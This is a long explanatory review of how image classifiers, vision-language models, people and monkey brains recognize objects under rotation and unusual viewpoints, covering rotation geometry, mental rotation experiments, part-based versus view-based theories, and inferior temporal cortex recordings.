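# Object recognition under unusual poses, viewpoints and three-dimensional rotation

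## Pose, viewpoint and rotation

Object recognition is the ability to tell what kind of thing an image shows. The same object can look very different depending on its orientation and the camera's position. People mostly cope with this and can still recognize a chair lying on its side. Many image classifiers, which are programs that name the objects in photographs, do far worse. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) tested Google's Inception-v3 classifier on images of school buses. It labeled a computer-rendered front view "school bus" with a confidence of 1.0, but it labeled a real photograph of a bus that had flipped over "snowplow" with a confidence of 0.92.

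Inception-v3 is long out of date, and newer models have partly solved the problem. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had people and models choose between two names for each rotated object. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose correctly 97.7% of the time, compared with 98.9% for people with unlimited viewing time. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude from the same period were still considerably less accurate when the objects weren't upright. Why does rotating a familiar object reduce a model's accuracy so much more than a person's, and how much of that difference have better data, training and network designs removed?

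### Describing how an object is turned

An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Three numbers give its position (sideways, up or down, and in depth), and three angles give its orientation. The angles are called yaw, pitch and roll, as they are for ships and aircraft. Yaw turns an object about its vertical axis, as a car turns at a corner. Pitch tips its front up or down, about an axis that runs from side to side. Roll turns it about the axis that runs from front to back, so a bus rolled by 180 degrees is on its roof.

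Viewpoint is the position and direction of the camera relative to the object, so it describes the same relation as pose. Walking around a parked bus and watching the bus revolve on a turntable give the same sequence of outlines. The photographs differ, though, because the background changes only when the viewer walks, and the light falls on new parts of the bus only when the bus turns.

Yaw, pitch and roll can refer to the axes of the object or of the camera, which matters when comparing studies. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, fix the three axes to the object. Klee, Biza and colleagues (2022), in *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images*, refer to the camera's roll axis. When a truck faces the camera head-on, the two roll axes line up, and a roll rotates the truck's image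 within the picture plane. When a truck seen from the side rolls about its own length, the camera sees first its roof or underside, and then its far side.

Most familiar objects have a canonical view, the upright, informative view from which people usually see and photograph them and most easily name them. Some objects don't have one. Ollikka and colleagues left pens out of their test because a pen has no clear upright pose, and balls because a ball looks the same from every angle. An unusual pose is an orientation far from the canonical view and rare in ordinary photographs. The cutoff is a convention, which Abbas and Deny set at about 10 degrees from upright. Angle alone is a poor measure of how strange a view is. Abbas and Deny never turned the truck in their study about its vertical axis, because a truck standing on its wheels is an ordinary sight whichever way it points.

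### What a rotation does to the image

In-plane rotation is rotation about the camera's line of sight. It turns the object's image without revealing new surfaces, like turning a photograph on a table. Out-of-plane rotation, about any other axis, hides some surfaces and reveals others. Abbas and Deny also distinguish in-plane rotation of the object against an upright background from rotation of the whole picture. Networks can respond differently to the two.

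A small calculation shows why the axis of rotation matters so much. Let x point to the right, y up and z along the line of sight, and let the image record only x and y. Two points on an object, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), differ only in depth, so both appear at (1, 0) in the image. Suppose the object is turned 90 degrees from this same starting position in two separate ways, about the line of sight (a roll) and about the vertical axis (a yaw).

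| Point on the object | Image point at the start | After a 90-degree roll | After a 90-degree yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The roll moves both points alike. The yaw sends them to opposite sides of the picture. The formulas for a turn through an angle θ make the reason plain:

Roll: x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ, and y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

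Yaw: x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ, and y′ = y

The picture after a roll can be computed exactly from the first image, because the new image coordinates depend only on x and y, which the image records. This is not possible for a yaw, because the new x depends on z, which the image does not record.

This example makes two simplifications. First, it ignores perspective. In a real camera nearer things look larger, so these particular points would land slightly apart, but any two points on a single line of sight would still coincide, and the argument holds for them. Second, it treats the object as transparent. A real bus is opaque, which makes the problem worse because the nearer point hides the farther one, and a photograph of the front of the bus doesn't show the back at all.

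*Equivariant amortized inference of poses for cryo-EM* (2024), a paper on finding the orientations of molecules in electron-microscope images, states the general result that two images made along the same viewing direction can differ only by an in-plane rotation. Two of the three angles in a pose therefore set the viewing direction, which determines the visible surfaces, and the third only rotates the image. To predict what an out-of-plane rotation will reveal, a person or program has to rely on something outside the image, such as experience with similar objects or an assumption that the object's left side resembles its right.

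### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an input, g for a rotation, gx for the rotated input and f for whatever the recognizer computes. The function f is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

A classifier that outputs "mug" both for a standing mug and for the same mug on its side is invariant to that rotation. The function is equivariant if

f(gx) = r(g) f(x)

where r(g) is a known change in the output that goes with the rotation g. A program that estimates pose is equivariant if its estimate turns by 30 degrees whenever the mug turns by 30 degrees. As Klee and colleagues note, invariance is the special case of equivariance in which r(g) leaves the output alone. (Rotations form what mathematicians call a group, hence the group theory in much of this literature.)

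A useful recognizer must be invariant to rotation but sensitive to whatever separates a mug from a bucket, and achieving both is difficult. Invariance alone is easy, since a program that outputs "mug" for every picture is perfectly invariant. In practice, recognition usually shows viewpoint tolerance, a partial invariance in which a response or a recognition rate persists over some range of rotations.

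To grasp a mug by its handle, a robot's controller needs the handle's direction, which the label "mug" doesn't contain. A program can discard the angle from an equivariant output to get an invariant one, but it can't recover the angle from the label.

When x is a photograph and the rotation is in-plane, a computer can calculate gx by turning the pixels. For an out-of-plane rotation, gx can only mean the photograph that the camera would have taken of the turned object, and no formula produces it from x. *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* (Howell, Klee and colleagues, 2023) states that three-dimensional rotations have no natural action on the two-dimensional plane. Other kinds of input, such as point clouds, avoid this problem. A point cloud is a list of surface positions in space, such as a depth sensor records, and a rotation matrix acts on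 it directly, as *Image to Sphere* (2023) points out. Much of the work on networks with built-in rotational symmetry therefore starts from point clouds, and its guarantees do not apply to photographs without additional methods.

### Image classifiers and how researchers test them

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The labels usually come from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs whose standard version has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label the highest probability. Inception-v3, the classifier in the school bus example, had a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet's test photographs.

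Almost all modern image classifiers are neural networks, which process an image in layers. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* explains that the network starts with the colors and brightnesses of single pixels, and each layer produces a more abstract description of the scene. The numbers in these descriptions are the network's features. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter matches at each place. Because the network uses the same filters everywhere, shifting an object shifts the responses by a corresponding amount. Rotating the object can change how strongly the filters match. For example, a filter that matches horizontal edges responds weakly once those edges are vertical. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and computes the features of each patch from a weighted mixture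 of information from all the patches.

Some models work without a fixed list of labels. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar features. To label a new image, a user writes a phrase for each candidate label ("a photo of a school bus", "a photo of a snowplow") and picks the one whose features are closest to the image's. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. This is called zero-shot labeling because the model needs no training examples for that particular list of labels. The phrases can also describe orientation. *V-CAPE* (2026) compared product photographs with phrases for a left, right or front view, and reports that zero-shot labeling of orientation remains difficult.

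Data are out-of-distribution when they are unlike the data a model was trained on. The flipped school bus is out-of-distribution in its pose, even though "school bus" is an ImageNet category. When an object belongs to an unknown category, a classifier may do best to give no answer. But Alcorn and colleagues argue that a classifier should still give a known object its usual label when the pose is strange.

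Comparing people with networks usually requires a forced-choice test, in which the observer must pick one of a few offered answers, so that chance performance is known. Ollikka and colleagues offered two names for each image, so blind guessing yields 50%. An observer who recognized only 40% of the objects and guessed on the rest would score about 70%. The wrong name was usually a strong wrong guess from another network, which made the choice harder than if it had been drawn at random. These scores are not comparable with top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

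### Naming, matching and reporting orientation

"Recognizing" an overturned kettle can mean naming it, seeing that it has the same shape as an upright kettle, or telling which way up it is. These are separate abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Matching an object across viewpoints does not require naming it. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, used trials of three images, two showing the same object from different viewpoints and one showing another object. The task was to pick the odd one out. Some of the objects were computer-generated abstract shapes that have no names. VGGT, a network that learns to predict depth and camera position from several views of a scene, scored 83.0% without naming any objects, and people scored 78.9%, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The difference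 was not statistically significant. Clinicians make a similar distinction with the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery, used in *Visual perception and processing in children with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, which has separate subtests for matching an object across viewpoints and for reaching stored knowledge about it.

Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, have done conspicuously badly at reporting orientation. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) gave 24 such models multiple-choice questions about orientation. The best scores were 54.2% on coarse questions, such as whether a car faces toward or away from the camera, and 45.0% on fine ones, such as the angle at which it stands. The questions marked the object with a box and specified the frame of reference, so that difficulty finding the object or understanding the wording would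 not be mistaken for difficulty with orientation.

A model that answers a question wrongly may still contain the information needed to answer it. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) examined the image-processing parts of four vision-language models and recovered the orientation of picture patches from their features to within about 3 degrees, although the complete models struggle with questions about orientation. It therefore matters whether a study inspects features or asks the model for an answer. *PoseBench* (2026) inspects features by taking an image of an object and retrieving the stored views with the most similar features, without asking a question in words.

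People can also recognize an object without knowing its orientation, most clearly after brain damage. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* (Harris, 2024) reviews cases of agnosia for object orientation, which typically follows injury to the right parietal lobe. Three of these patients could recognize an upside-down penguin but said it was upright about half the time. One of them drew a bus upright when asked to copy a drawing of it rotated by 90 degrees. Healthy people show a milder version of this deficit when they see objects only briefly. In one experiment by Harris and colleagues, participants saw two line drawings for 70 milliseconds each. They gave the correct orientation for only about 70% of the objects they recognized, and did no better than chance for objects they failed to recognize.

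So people can name an object without knowing its orientation, but under these conditions they did not identify the orientation unless they could also name the object. Harris concludes that the visual system first identifies an object, largely regardless of how it is turned, and then works out its orientation. That conclusion has to be reconciled with the old and well-replicated finding that people take longer to name an object the further it is turned from upright.

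## How people recognize turned objects

People usually name a turned object correctly, but they take longer to do it. Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, showed 16 Harvard students watercolor drawings of 36 objects and asked them to name each one aloud as fast as they could. Every drawing appeared at six in-plane rotations, 60 degrees apart. On the first pass through the set, the students took 129 milliseconds longer to name upside-down drawings than upright ones. Their error rate, averaged over all passes, stayed between 3% and 5% at every angle and showed no trend.

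Rotation slowed naming more when Jolicoeur showed black-and-white outline drawings to 12 other students. They took 280 milliseconds longer to name drawings turned 120 degrees than upright ones, compared with 102 milliseconds for the watercolors. Jolicoeur suspected that color had helped the first group, since rotation doesn't change an object's color. Naming times rose roughly in a straight line up to 120 degrees, but students named upside-down drawings faster than they would have if that trend had continued. Some objects, such as a television set, look much the same upside down, and parts that are side by side stay side by side after a half turn.

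Turning an object also reduces accuracy when the task is harder or the viewing time shorter. In experiments by Yin, which Diamond reviews in *Why faces are and are not special*, people studied pictures of faces, houses, airplanes and other things and later had to recognize the ones they had seen. They did worse with every class of object when the pictures were upside down, and the loss was by far the largest for faces. Tarr and Pinker (1989), in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*, describe an experiment in which Jolicoeur and Landau flashed letters and digits very briefly. Errors increased with the angle from upright, although the experimenters estimated that 15 more milliseconds of viewing would have removed the effect of a half turn.

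Human recognition therefore tolerates changes in viewpoint but is not rotation invariant. When the object is familiar and people have enough time, rotation mainly slows recognition.

### Mental rotation

Jolicoeur's straight line resembles an earlier, more famous one that Shepard and Metzler (1971) reported in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*. They showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. The participants pulled one lever if the two drawings showed the same shape and another if they didn't. In the "different" pairs, one object was a mirror image of the other, so participants couldn't tell them apart by spotting a distinctive part.

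When the two objects had the same orientation, people took about one second to see that they matched. When the orientations differed by 180 degrees, people took four to six seconds, depending on the person. Between these two angles, the time rose almost linearly, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Only 3.2% of responses were wrong.

Out-of-plane rotations took no longer than in-plane ones, which is surprising because only out-of-plane rotations require information about depth. All eight participants said they saw the drawings as solid objects and imagined turning one until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler had also left out views in which one part of the object completely hid another, so participants never had to guess at a hidden part.

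Whether people turn a whole mental image is disputed. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argued that people compare the two objects piece by piece, and some doubted that the task involves imagery at all. The rise in response time with the angle between the objects is well established, but it comes from tasks in which people match unfamiliar shapes, which is a different ability from naming objects.

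To test whether naming depends on mental rotation, Jolicoeur asked another 12 students whether each rotated drawing would face left or right if it were upright. Most researchers think this judgment requires mental rotation. For the 34 drawings he could compare across the two tasks, response times rose equally steeply in both as rotation increased up to 120 degrees. He concluded that people may mentally rotate a drawing to name it for the first time.

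However, two different processes can slow down at the same rate. Lawson and colleagues had people name objects and make left-right judgments about them while the objects turned or seemed to turn. The perceived motion affected the left-right judgments, as expected if people were mentally rotating the objects with or against it, but it didn't affect naming times. Cooper and Shepard also raised a logical difficulty in the 1970s. To turn a shape upright, a person must know where its top is, which seems to require having already recognized it.

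### Canonical views

*What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) summarizes four experiments in which Palmer, Rosch and Chase (1981) studied how people respond to objects seen from different directions. One group of participants rated 12 photographs of each of a small set of familiar objects, taken from the front, back, side and top and from angles in between. A second group formed a mental image of each object and described which surfaces they could see in it, and a third photographed the objects from the viewpoint they liked best. Participants favored the same views each time, mostly three-quarter views that show several surfaces at once.

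In the fourth experiment, people named objects fastest in the views that the earlier groups had preferred, and took steadily longer as the views became less canonical. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994) point out in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* that errors were rare even for the worst views.

Twelve photographs cover only a few viewpoints. Blanz and colleagues instead let 64 people turn computer models freely and choose a view for a sales brochure. For cows, cars and chairs, the main clusters of chosen views were 35 to 42 degrees to either side of the front and 8 to 15 degrees above the horizontal. People chose views of aircraft from below as well as from above, which suggests they were drawing on how they normally see them.

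Familiarity can't fully explain why some views are easier to recognize than others. In an experiment by Edelman and Bülthoff that Blanz and colleagues also review, people learned new objects by watching them turn through a wide range of viewpoints, yet they still recognized some of those views faster and more accurately than others. The best view also depends on the task. People studying an object for a later memory test spent the most time on views lined up with its main axes or faces, rather than on three-quarter views.

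### What the brain might store

Two theories dominated the attempt to explain these findings. They differ over what a person remembers about an object's shape.

Marr and Nishihara proposed in 1978 that people remember a structural description, a record of an object's parts and how they fit together in three dimensions. In their account, the visual system recovers the object's solid shape from the image, finds one of the object's own axes, such as the one along its longest dimension, and describes the position of each part relative to that axis. Because the axis turns with the object, the description stays the same in every pose, and the system can compare it directly with descriptions in memory. Recognition should suffer only when the axis is hard to find, for example when a long object points straight at the viewer.

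Biederman's version needs less information from the image. It builds objects from a small set of simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, and records only qualitative relations between them. A mug might be a cylinder with a curved tube attached to its side. The visual system can identify a geon without exact measurements, using features that survive most changes of viewpoint. Bülthoff and colleagues report that Biederman and Gerhardstein qualified the theory in 1993. A description stays the same only while the same parts remain visible, so one object may need several descriptions. A change of view should not impair recognition if the description stays the same, but performance should drop sharply when a part appears or disappears.

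The rival theory holds that people remember views. Each stored view records how the object looked from one direction, largely in two dimensions. A new image activates the stored views that resemble it, and recognition becomes slower or less reliable as the resemblance weakens. Poggio and Edelman gave this idea a mathematical form. Let x be a list of measurements from the new image, such as the positions of the object's corners, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the same measurements in the stored views. The evidence that the image shows this object is

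f(x) = Σ cᵢ exp(−‖x − tᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where the weights cᵢ are learned and σ sets how far the influence of each view extends. The system recognizes the object if f(x) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the difference between two images is the angle between their viewpoints. With stored views at 0 and 60 degrees, weights of 1 and a σ of 30 degrees, f is 1.14 at either stored view and 1.21 halfway between them. It drops to 0.62 at 90 degrees and 0.14 at 120 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, the system recognizes the object between its stored views and a little way beyond them, but not farther away.

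A machine could do better with the same two views. Ullman and Basri showed that, if perspective is ignored, the position of a point in a new view is a weighted sum of its positions in a few stored ones. For a yaw, this follows from the formula x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ. Let x₁ be the point's horizontal position in the first view and x₂ its position after a yaw of α. Eliminating the unknown depth z gives

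x′ = [x₁ sin(α − θ) + x₂ sin θ] / sin α

Two images therefore supply the depth that one image lacks, if the system can match each point in one to its counterpart in the other. This method would recognize an object equally well at every yaw, however far from the stored views, so it is a useful comparison with what people do.

The parts theory and the views theory make different predictions:

| Situation | Stored parts | Stored views |
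|---|---|---|
| A new object, learned from one direction | No cost while the same parts are visible, then a sudden one | A cost that grows with the angle from the learned view |
| A familiar object | No cost unless the view hides parts or the main axis | Little cost near commonly seen views, more elsewhere |
| Repeated exposure | Learning carries over to new angles that show the same parts | Learning helps at the practiced angles and close to them |

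### Practice and new angles

Practice nearly eliminates the effect of rotation on recognition, and how it does so should distinguish between the theories. Jolicoeur had 36 students name one set of drawings five times, at different angles, and then name a new set. The effect of angle shrank with practice but returned in full for the new drawings, so the students had learned something about those particular objects rather than how to read rotated pictures in general. But as Tarr and Pinker noted, the students could have stored either several views of each object or one description that works at every angle.

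Tarr and Pinker therefore tested practiced objects at new angles. In their first experiment, 12 people learned three letter-like characters and judged whether each one was normal or mirror-reversed. The characters had similar features, so that people couldn't rely on a single telltale detail, and a small foot marked the bottom of each, so that they didn't have to work out which way was up. At first, each degree of rotation added 3.52 milliseconds to response time. After 12 blocks of practice at four orientations, it added only 1.00. Tarr and Pinker then mixed in four new orientations. Each degree added 4.08 milliseconds at the new orientations but still only 1.04 at the practiced ones.

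A mirror-image judgment is a poor test of recognition because it may require mental rotation even if recognition does not. But the same pattern appeared when Tarr and Pinker asked people to name characters, and when Tarr used solid objects made of cubes, turned in depth. After practice, naming time depended on how far the character or object was turned from the nearest familiar view. This is very hard to explain if people had built a single description that holds at every angle.

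Bülthoff and Edelman's bent-wire objects produced errors as well as delays. People learned each computer-generated wire shape from a limited range of viewpoints and often failed to recognize it from others. Hidden surfaces can't explain this, because thin wire hides almost nothing from any direction. A lack of depth information can't fully explain it, since showing the objects in stereo only partly helped. Errors increased with distance from the learned views, which the interpolation formula predicts but Ullman and Basri's method does not.

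Defenders of geons can reasonably reply that their theory never implied people could tell one bent wire from another at every viewpoint, because the wires have much the same parts. People rarely have to make such difficult distinctions outside a laboratory. When they only need to tell a cat from a car, their speed and accuracy often vary little with viewpoint, as Bülthoff and colleagues acknowledge.

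### Trouble for both theories, and hybrids

Jolicoeur's original result is hard to reconcile with Marr and Nishihara's theory. An in-plane rotation leaves an object's longest axis just as visible as before, so it shouldn't matter how far the drawing has turned. Later experiments count against one possible defense of the theory, that people start looking for the object's top at the top of the picture and take longer to find it when it is elsewhere. Showing people in advance where the top would be did not reduce the delay caused by rotation.

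The views theory also has problems. Jolicoeur and Milliken had people name some objects only upright and others at many angles, with the two kinds mixed together. Afterward, rotation impaired naming less than before, and the improvement was equal for both kinds, although people had never seen the first kind rotated and so had no rotated views of them to store. The theory is also hard to test on everyday objects. If people name a cup equally fast from all sides, the theory's supporters can say that those people have stored views from all sides. Bülthoff and colleagues acknowledge this problem and used unfamiliar shapes because of it. Demeyer and colleagues also caution that impaired recognition of rotated objects doesn't prove that the stored representation depends on viewpoint, since the impairment could arise at some other stage.

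Most later accounts use ideas from both sides. Tarr and Pinker had already combined stored views with a process that turns the image toward the nearest one. Biederman's revised theory gives each object several part descriptions, which makes it similar to a collection of views that each cover a wide range of angles. Hummel, who had worked with Biederman, proposed that people form a description of an object's parts when they attend to it, and a more view-like record even when they don't. Thoma, Davidoff and Hummel (2007), in *Priming of plane-rotated objects depends on attention and view familiarity*, tested this idea with priming, in which seeing an object once makes people faster to name it later. How much priming remained after an in-plane rotation depended on whether people had attended to the first picture and on how familiar the view was, which is hard to explain with only one kind of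 representation.

These accounts also help explain how Harris's patients could name an object without knowing which way up it was, which should be impossible if naming always began with turning the object upright. An unusual view may activate the stored views or parts more weakly, so the evidence takes longer to reach the threshold. Naming would then slow down with angle even though the person never works out the angle.

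## Viewpoint tolerance in the primate visual system and in network layers

Researchers have tested theories of stored parts and stored views by recording from single neurons in monkeys, whose visual system closely resembles ours. Unlike response times, these recordings show how a neuron's firing changes as an object turns.

Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that supports visual recognition. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1) and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, estimate that signals take less than 100 milliseconds to travel from V1 to IT. V1 neurons respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene. Many IT neurons respond to complex shapes, such as faces, and tolerate some change in position,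 size and pose.

### Untangling the views of an object

DiCarlo and Cox describe the work of the ventral stream geometrically. About a million cells carry the image from the eye to the brain, and their firing rates define one point in a space with about a million dimensions. When a face turns, its image changes and the point moves along a curved path. The points for all views of the face form a curved surface, which they call the object's manifold.

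In the signals from the eye, the surfaces of two faces are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They don't cross, so the signals contain enough information to tell the faces apart, but no flat boundary separates them. Flat boundaries matter because a single neuron can apply one. Suppose a neuron fires whenever

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … > b

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the firing rates of its inputs, w₁, w₂ and so on are weights, and b is a threshold. Two objects are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold makes the neuron fire for every view of one object and for no view of the other. In this account, each stage of the ventral stream brings objects closer to being linearly separable.

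As a toy example, suppose two neurons respond to object A at angle θ with (cos θ, sin θ) and to object B with (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ), measured as differences from their resting rates. The views of A form a circle inside the circle of B's views, so no straight line separates them. A third neuron that sums the squares of these two responses would respond with 1 to every view of A and 4 to every view of B, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the objects at any angle.

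The first two neurons still indicate θ. A brain that kept only the third neuron's response could identify the object but would lose its pose. DiCarlo and Cox argue that each IT neuron tolerates only limited changes, but that the IT population separates objects while preserving their pose.

DiCarlo and Cox had weaker evidence for rotation than for other changes. An earlier experiment had varied objects' position and size, but not their pose. In that experiment, a linear classifier, which applies a weighted sum like the one above, could read an object's category from about 200 IT neurons but failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. To illustrate how pose is untangled, DiCarlo and Cox used simulated IT neurons whose responses they had specified themselves. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2017) later measured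 linear separability in rats, using 23 views of each object. Objects were more separable in a higher visual area than in V1, and the higher area also generalized better to new views.

### Neurons tuned to particular views

In *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys* (1995), Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio looked for the stored views that Poggio and Edelman's theory requires. They trained two rhesus monkeys on unfamiliar computer-generated objects, some like bent wires and others like lumpy spheres. In each round, a monkey saw a target object rocking 15 degrees to either side of one view. It then saw a series of still images and pressed one lever for the target and another for any other object. After months of training, the monkeys recognized some of these objects from every viewpoint, with more than 95% accuracy for each view.

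The researchers recorded from 970 IT neurons, and 61 of them were tuned to one or two views of a target. Such a neuron fired less as the object turned away from its best view. The researchers fitted these responses with the bell-shaped function from Poggio and Edelman's formula and found an average σ of about 29 degrees. At that width, a view 60 degrees from the best one produces about 12% of the maximum response above baseline. Different neurons responded to different views of the same wire, and only three responded to a particular object from every viewpoint.

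A monkey can therefore recognize an object from all sides even though nearly all the neurons selective for it respond to only some of its views, as the views theory predicts. However, the neurons might have been responding to a simpler feature visible only in certain views. The researchers thought this unlikely, because other objects that shared conspicuous features with the targets barely affected the neurons, but they acknowledged that they could not rule it out. Defenders of geons could also object to the use of bent wires, as they could in Bülthoff and Edelman's experiments.

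Most neurons were also sensitive to in-plane rotation, with 8 of the 11 tested responding differently depending on the object's angle in the picture. But the monkeys' recognition of objects rotated in-plane improved over a few sessions without any feedback, whereas their recognition of objects rotated in depth hardly changed in as many as 15 sessions.

### From single views to whole heads

Brain scans reveal six small regions in the monkey's temporal lobe that respond mainly to faces. Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, recorded from four of these face patches in two monkeys. They used 200 pictures of 25 people, each with the head in eight orientations, including left and right profiles, a front view and the back of the head. The patches differed in how they responded when a head turned:

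| Face patch | Typical response to a turning head | Neurons that distinguished between people | Average response latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML and MF (middle) | Strong for particular views | 19% | 88 ms |
| AL (farther forward) | Similar for mirror-image views | 45% | 104 ms |
| AM (farthest forward) | Similar for almost all views except the back of the head | 73% | 124 ms |

AL neurons showed an unexpected mirror symmetry. Of 215 AL neurons, 92 fired at least twice as strongly for a full profile as for a front view, and these 92 responded almost equally to left and right profiles. In AM, the pattern of activity for one person's left profile was more like the pattern for the same person looking up than the pattern for another person's left profile. The monkeys had never met the people pictured, so this tolerance extended to new faces.

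Freiwald and Tsao proposed that each stage pools the outputs of the one before it. An AL neuron could add up signals from neurons tuned to one person's left and right profiles, and an AM neuron could add up signals for all views of that person. Booth and Rolls (1998) describe a similar hypothesis, that the brain builds view-independent responses by associating the outputs of neurons tuned to different views. The increasing latencies support such a chain, but the connections are probably not all one-way. In *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit revealed by fMRI*, Liu, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) combined brain scans with drugs that temporarily silenced parts of the system, and found influences in both directions.

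It isn't clear how far the face results apply to other objects. All faces have roughly the same three-dimensional shape, so experience with one face helps to predict how another will look when it turns, but is much less helpful for predicting how a chair will look. Leibo, Mutch and Poggio (2011) use this argument in *Why The Brain Separates Face Recognition From Object Recognition* to explain why the brain has separate regions for faces.

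The human evidence for mirror-symmetric responses to faces is mixed. *Representational geometry* (2013), a review, describes a study that found them in many higher visual areas. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) cites another study that found them in one human face area but not in a second. It also cites critics who attribute such results to simple properties of the images.

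### Pose remains available

Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, found that IT as a whole carries more explicit information about pose than V4, although the progression from ML to AM might suggest that the ventral stream gradually discards pose. They recorded from V4 and IT while monkeys viewed 5,760 images of 64 objects, including animals, cars, chairs and faces. The objects varied in position, size and pose and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. They then trained linear decoders to estimate these properties from the neurons' activity.

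The decoders read out position, size and pose more accurately from IT than from V4, and with IT activity they matched human performance. In a network trained to categorize objects, decoding accuracy also rose in later layers, although the network was not trained to report pose.

A simple weighted sum can extract more information from IT than from the eye, even though IT has no more information about the scene. Later stages can't recover information that earlier stages failed to pass on, but they can make it easier to extract, as in the toy example, where a third neuron made identity easy to read without removing the angle. Viewpoint tolerance therefore doesn't require the brain to discard information about pose, and recognition and pose estimation can share most of the same processing.

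The finding also makes Harris's patients more puzzling, since the orientation information they seem to lack should be available in IT. One possible explanation is that reporting an object's orientation also depends on the parietal cortex, where these patients typically have damage.

### Tolerance that develops over time

Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, showed two monkeys 45 everyday objects that the animals had not been trained on. Each object appeared for 200 milliseconds in profile and again turned by about 45 degrees. In 84 of 111 IT neurons, the objects that produced strong responses in one view also tended to produce them in the other. This is far more tolerance than Logothetis and colleagues found for bent wires. Ratan Murty and Arun attribute the difference mainly to the objects, since a wire's image changes drastically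 as it turns.

They then divided the responses into 20-millisecond slices and trained linear classifiers on each slice. To test for view-invariant identity, they trained a classifier on one view of the objects and tested it on the other. For objects that look much narrower when turned, such as a deer or a motorcycle, the classifiers decoded the view best 80 milliseconds after the image appeared, identity within a single view best at 100 milliseconds, and identity across views best at 140 milliseconds. For rounder objects, whose images change less, identification across views peaked at 120 milliseconds.

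The debate between part-based and view-based theories may therefore have been partly about timing, because the same neurons can be sensitive to viewpoint at first and more tolerant of it moments later. But the early signal doesn't necessarily represent pose. It may reflect simpler differences between images, since profile views are wider and a simple pixel comparison predicted the early responses better than the other models tested. The later tolerance was also incomplete, as the classifiers always did better within a view than across views.

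In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* (2017), Ratan Murty and Arun chose changes in size, position and rotation that altered the images by equal amounts. IT neurons still generalized more strongly and more quickly across size and position than across in-plane or out-of-plane rotation, so the amount of image change doesn't fully explain why rotation is difficult. Deep networks showed a similar order of difficulty. Ratan Murty and Arun also reported, in *Effect of silhouetting and inversion on view invariance* (2017), that responses to natural objects matched responses to their silhouettes early on but matched responses to inverted versions only later.

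### Recurrence and hard views

Some of this delay may come from recurrent processing, in which signals travel between neurons in the same area or back from later areas to earlier ones. Freiwald and Tsao found that view-invariant information about identity built up over time in AL and AM, a buildup that a single forward pass doesn't easily explain. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) also reports rapid, coordinated changes in IT's code, and uses the face patches to test whether IT processes faces differently from other objects.

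Some recognition works without extensive feedback. DiCarlo and Cox note that the earliest IT activity, at about 125 milliseconds, already supports reliable recognition, which is too early for signals to have travelled up to IT, back to V1 and up again. They expected feedback to matter more for severely foreshortened views, where different objects can produce the same image and the brain has to rely on prior knowledge.

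In 2019, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues tested the role of recurrence with images that monkeys and people recognized but feedforward networks, which pass signals in one direction only, got wrong. Activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex became good enough to identify the object about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for images that the networks also got right. The feedforward networks predicted this late activity poorly. Shallower networks with recurrent connections and very deep feedforward networks both predicted it better, which suggests that additional layers can replace some of the recurrence. The difficult images differed in more than pose, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the delay rotation caused.

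Recognizing objects from the hardest views may require brain areas beyond the ventral stream. In 2021, Bonnen, Yamins and Wagner reanalyzed published visual discrimination experiments, focusing on the perirhinal cortex, a part of the medial temporal lobe that receives signals from IT. Networks that modeled the ventral stream performed about as well as participants with perirhinal damage, and participants without it did better than both. In 2023, the same researchers reported that people performed about as well as a linear readout of monkey IT when they saw objects only briefly, and far better when they had more time. The neural network VGGT has since equaled people at matching objects across views, so the task doesn't require anything unique to brains.

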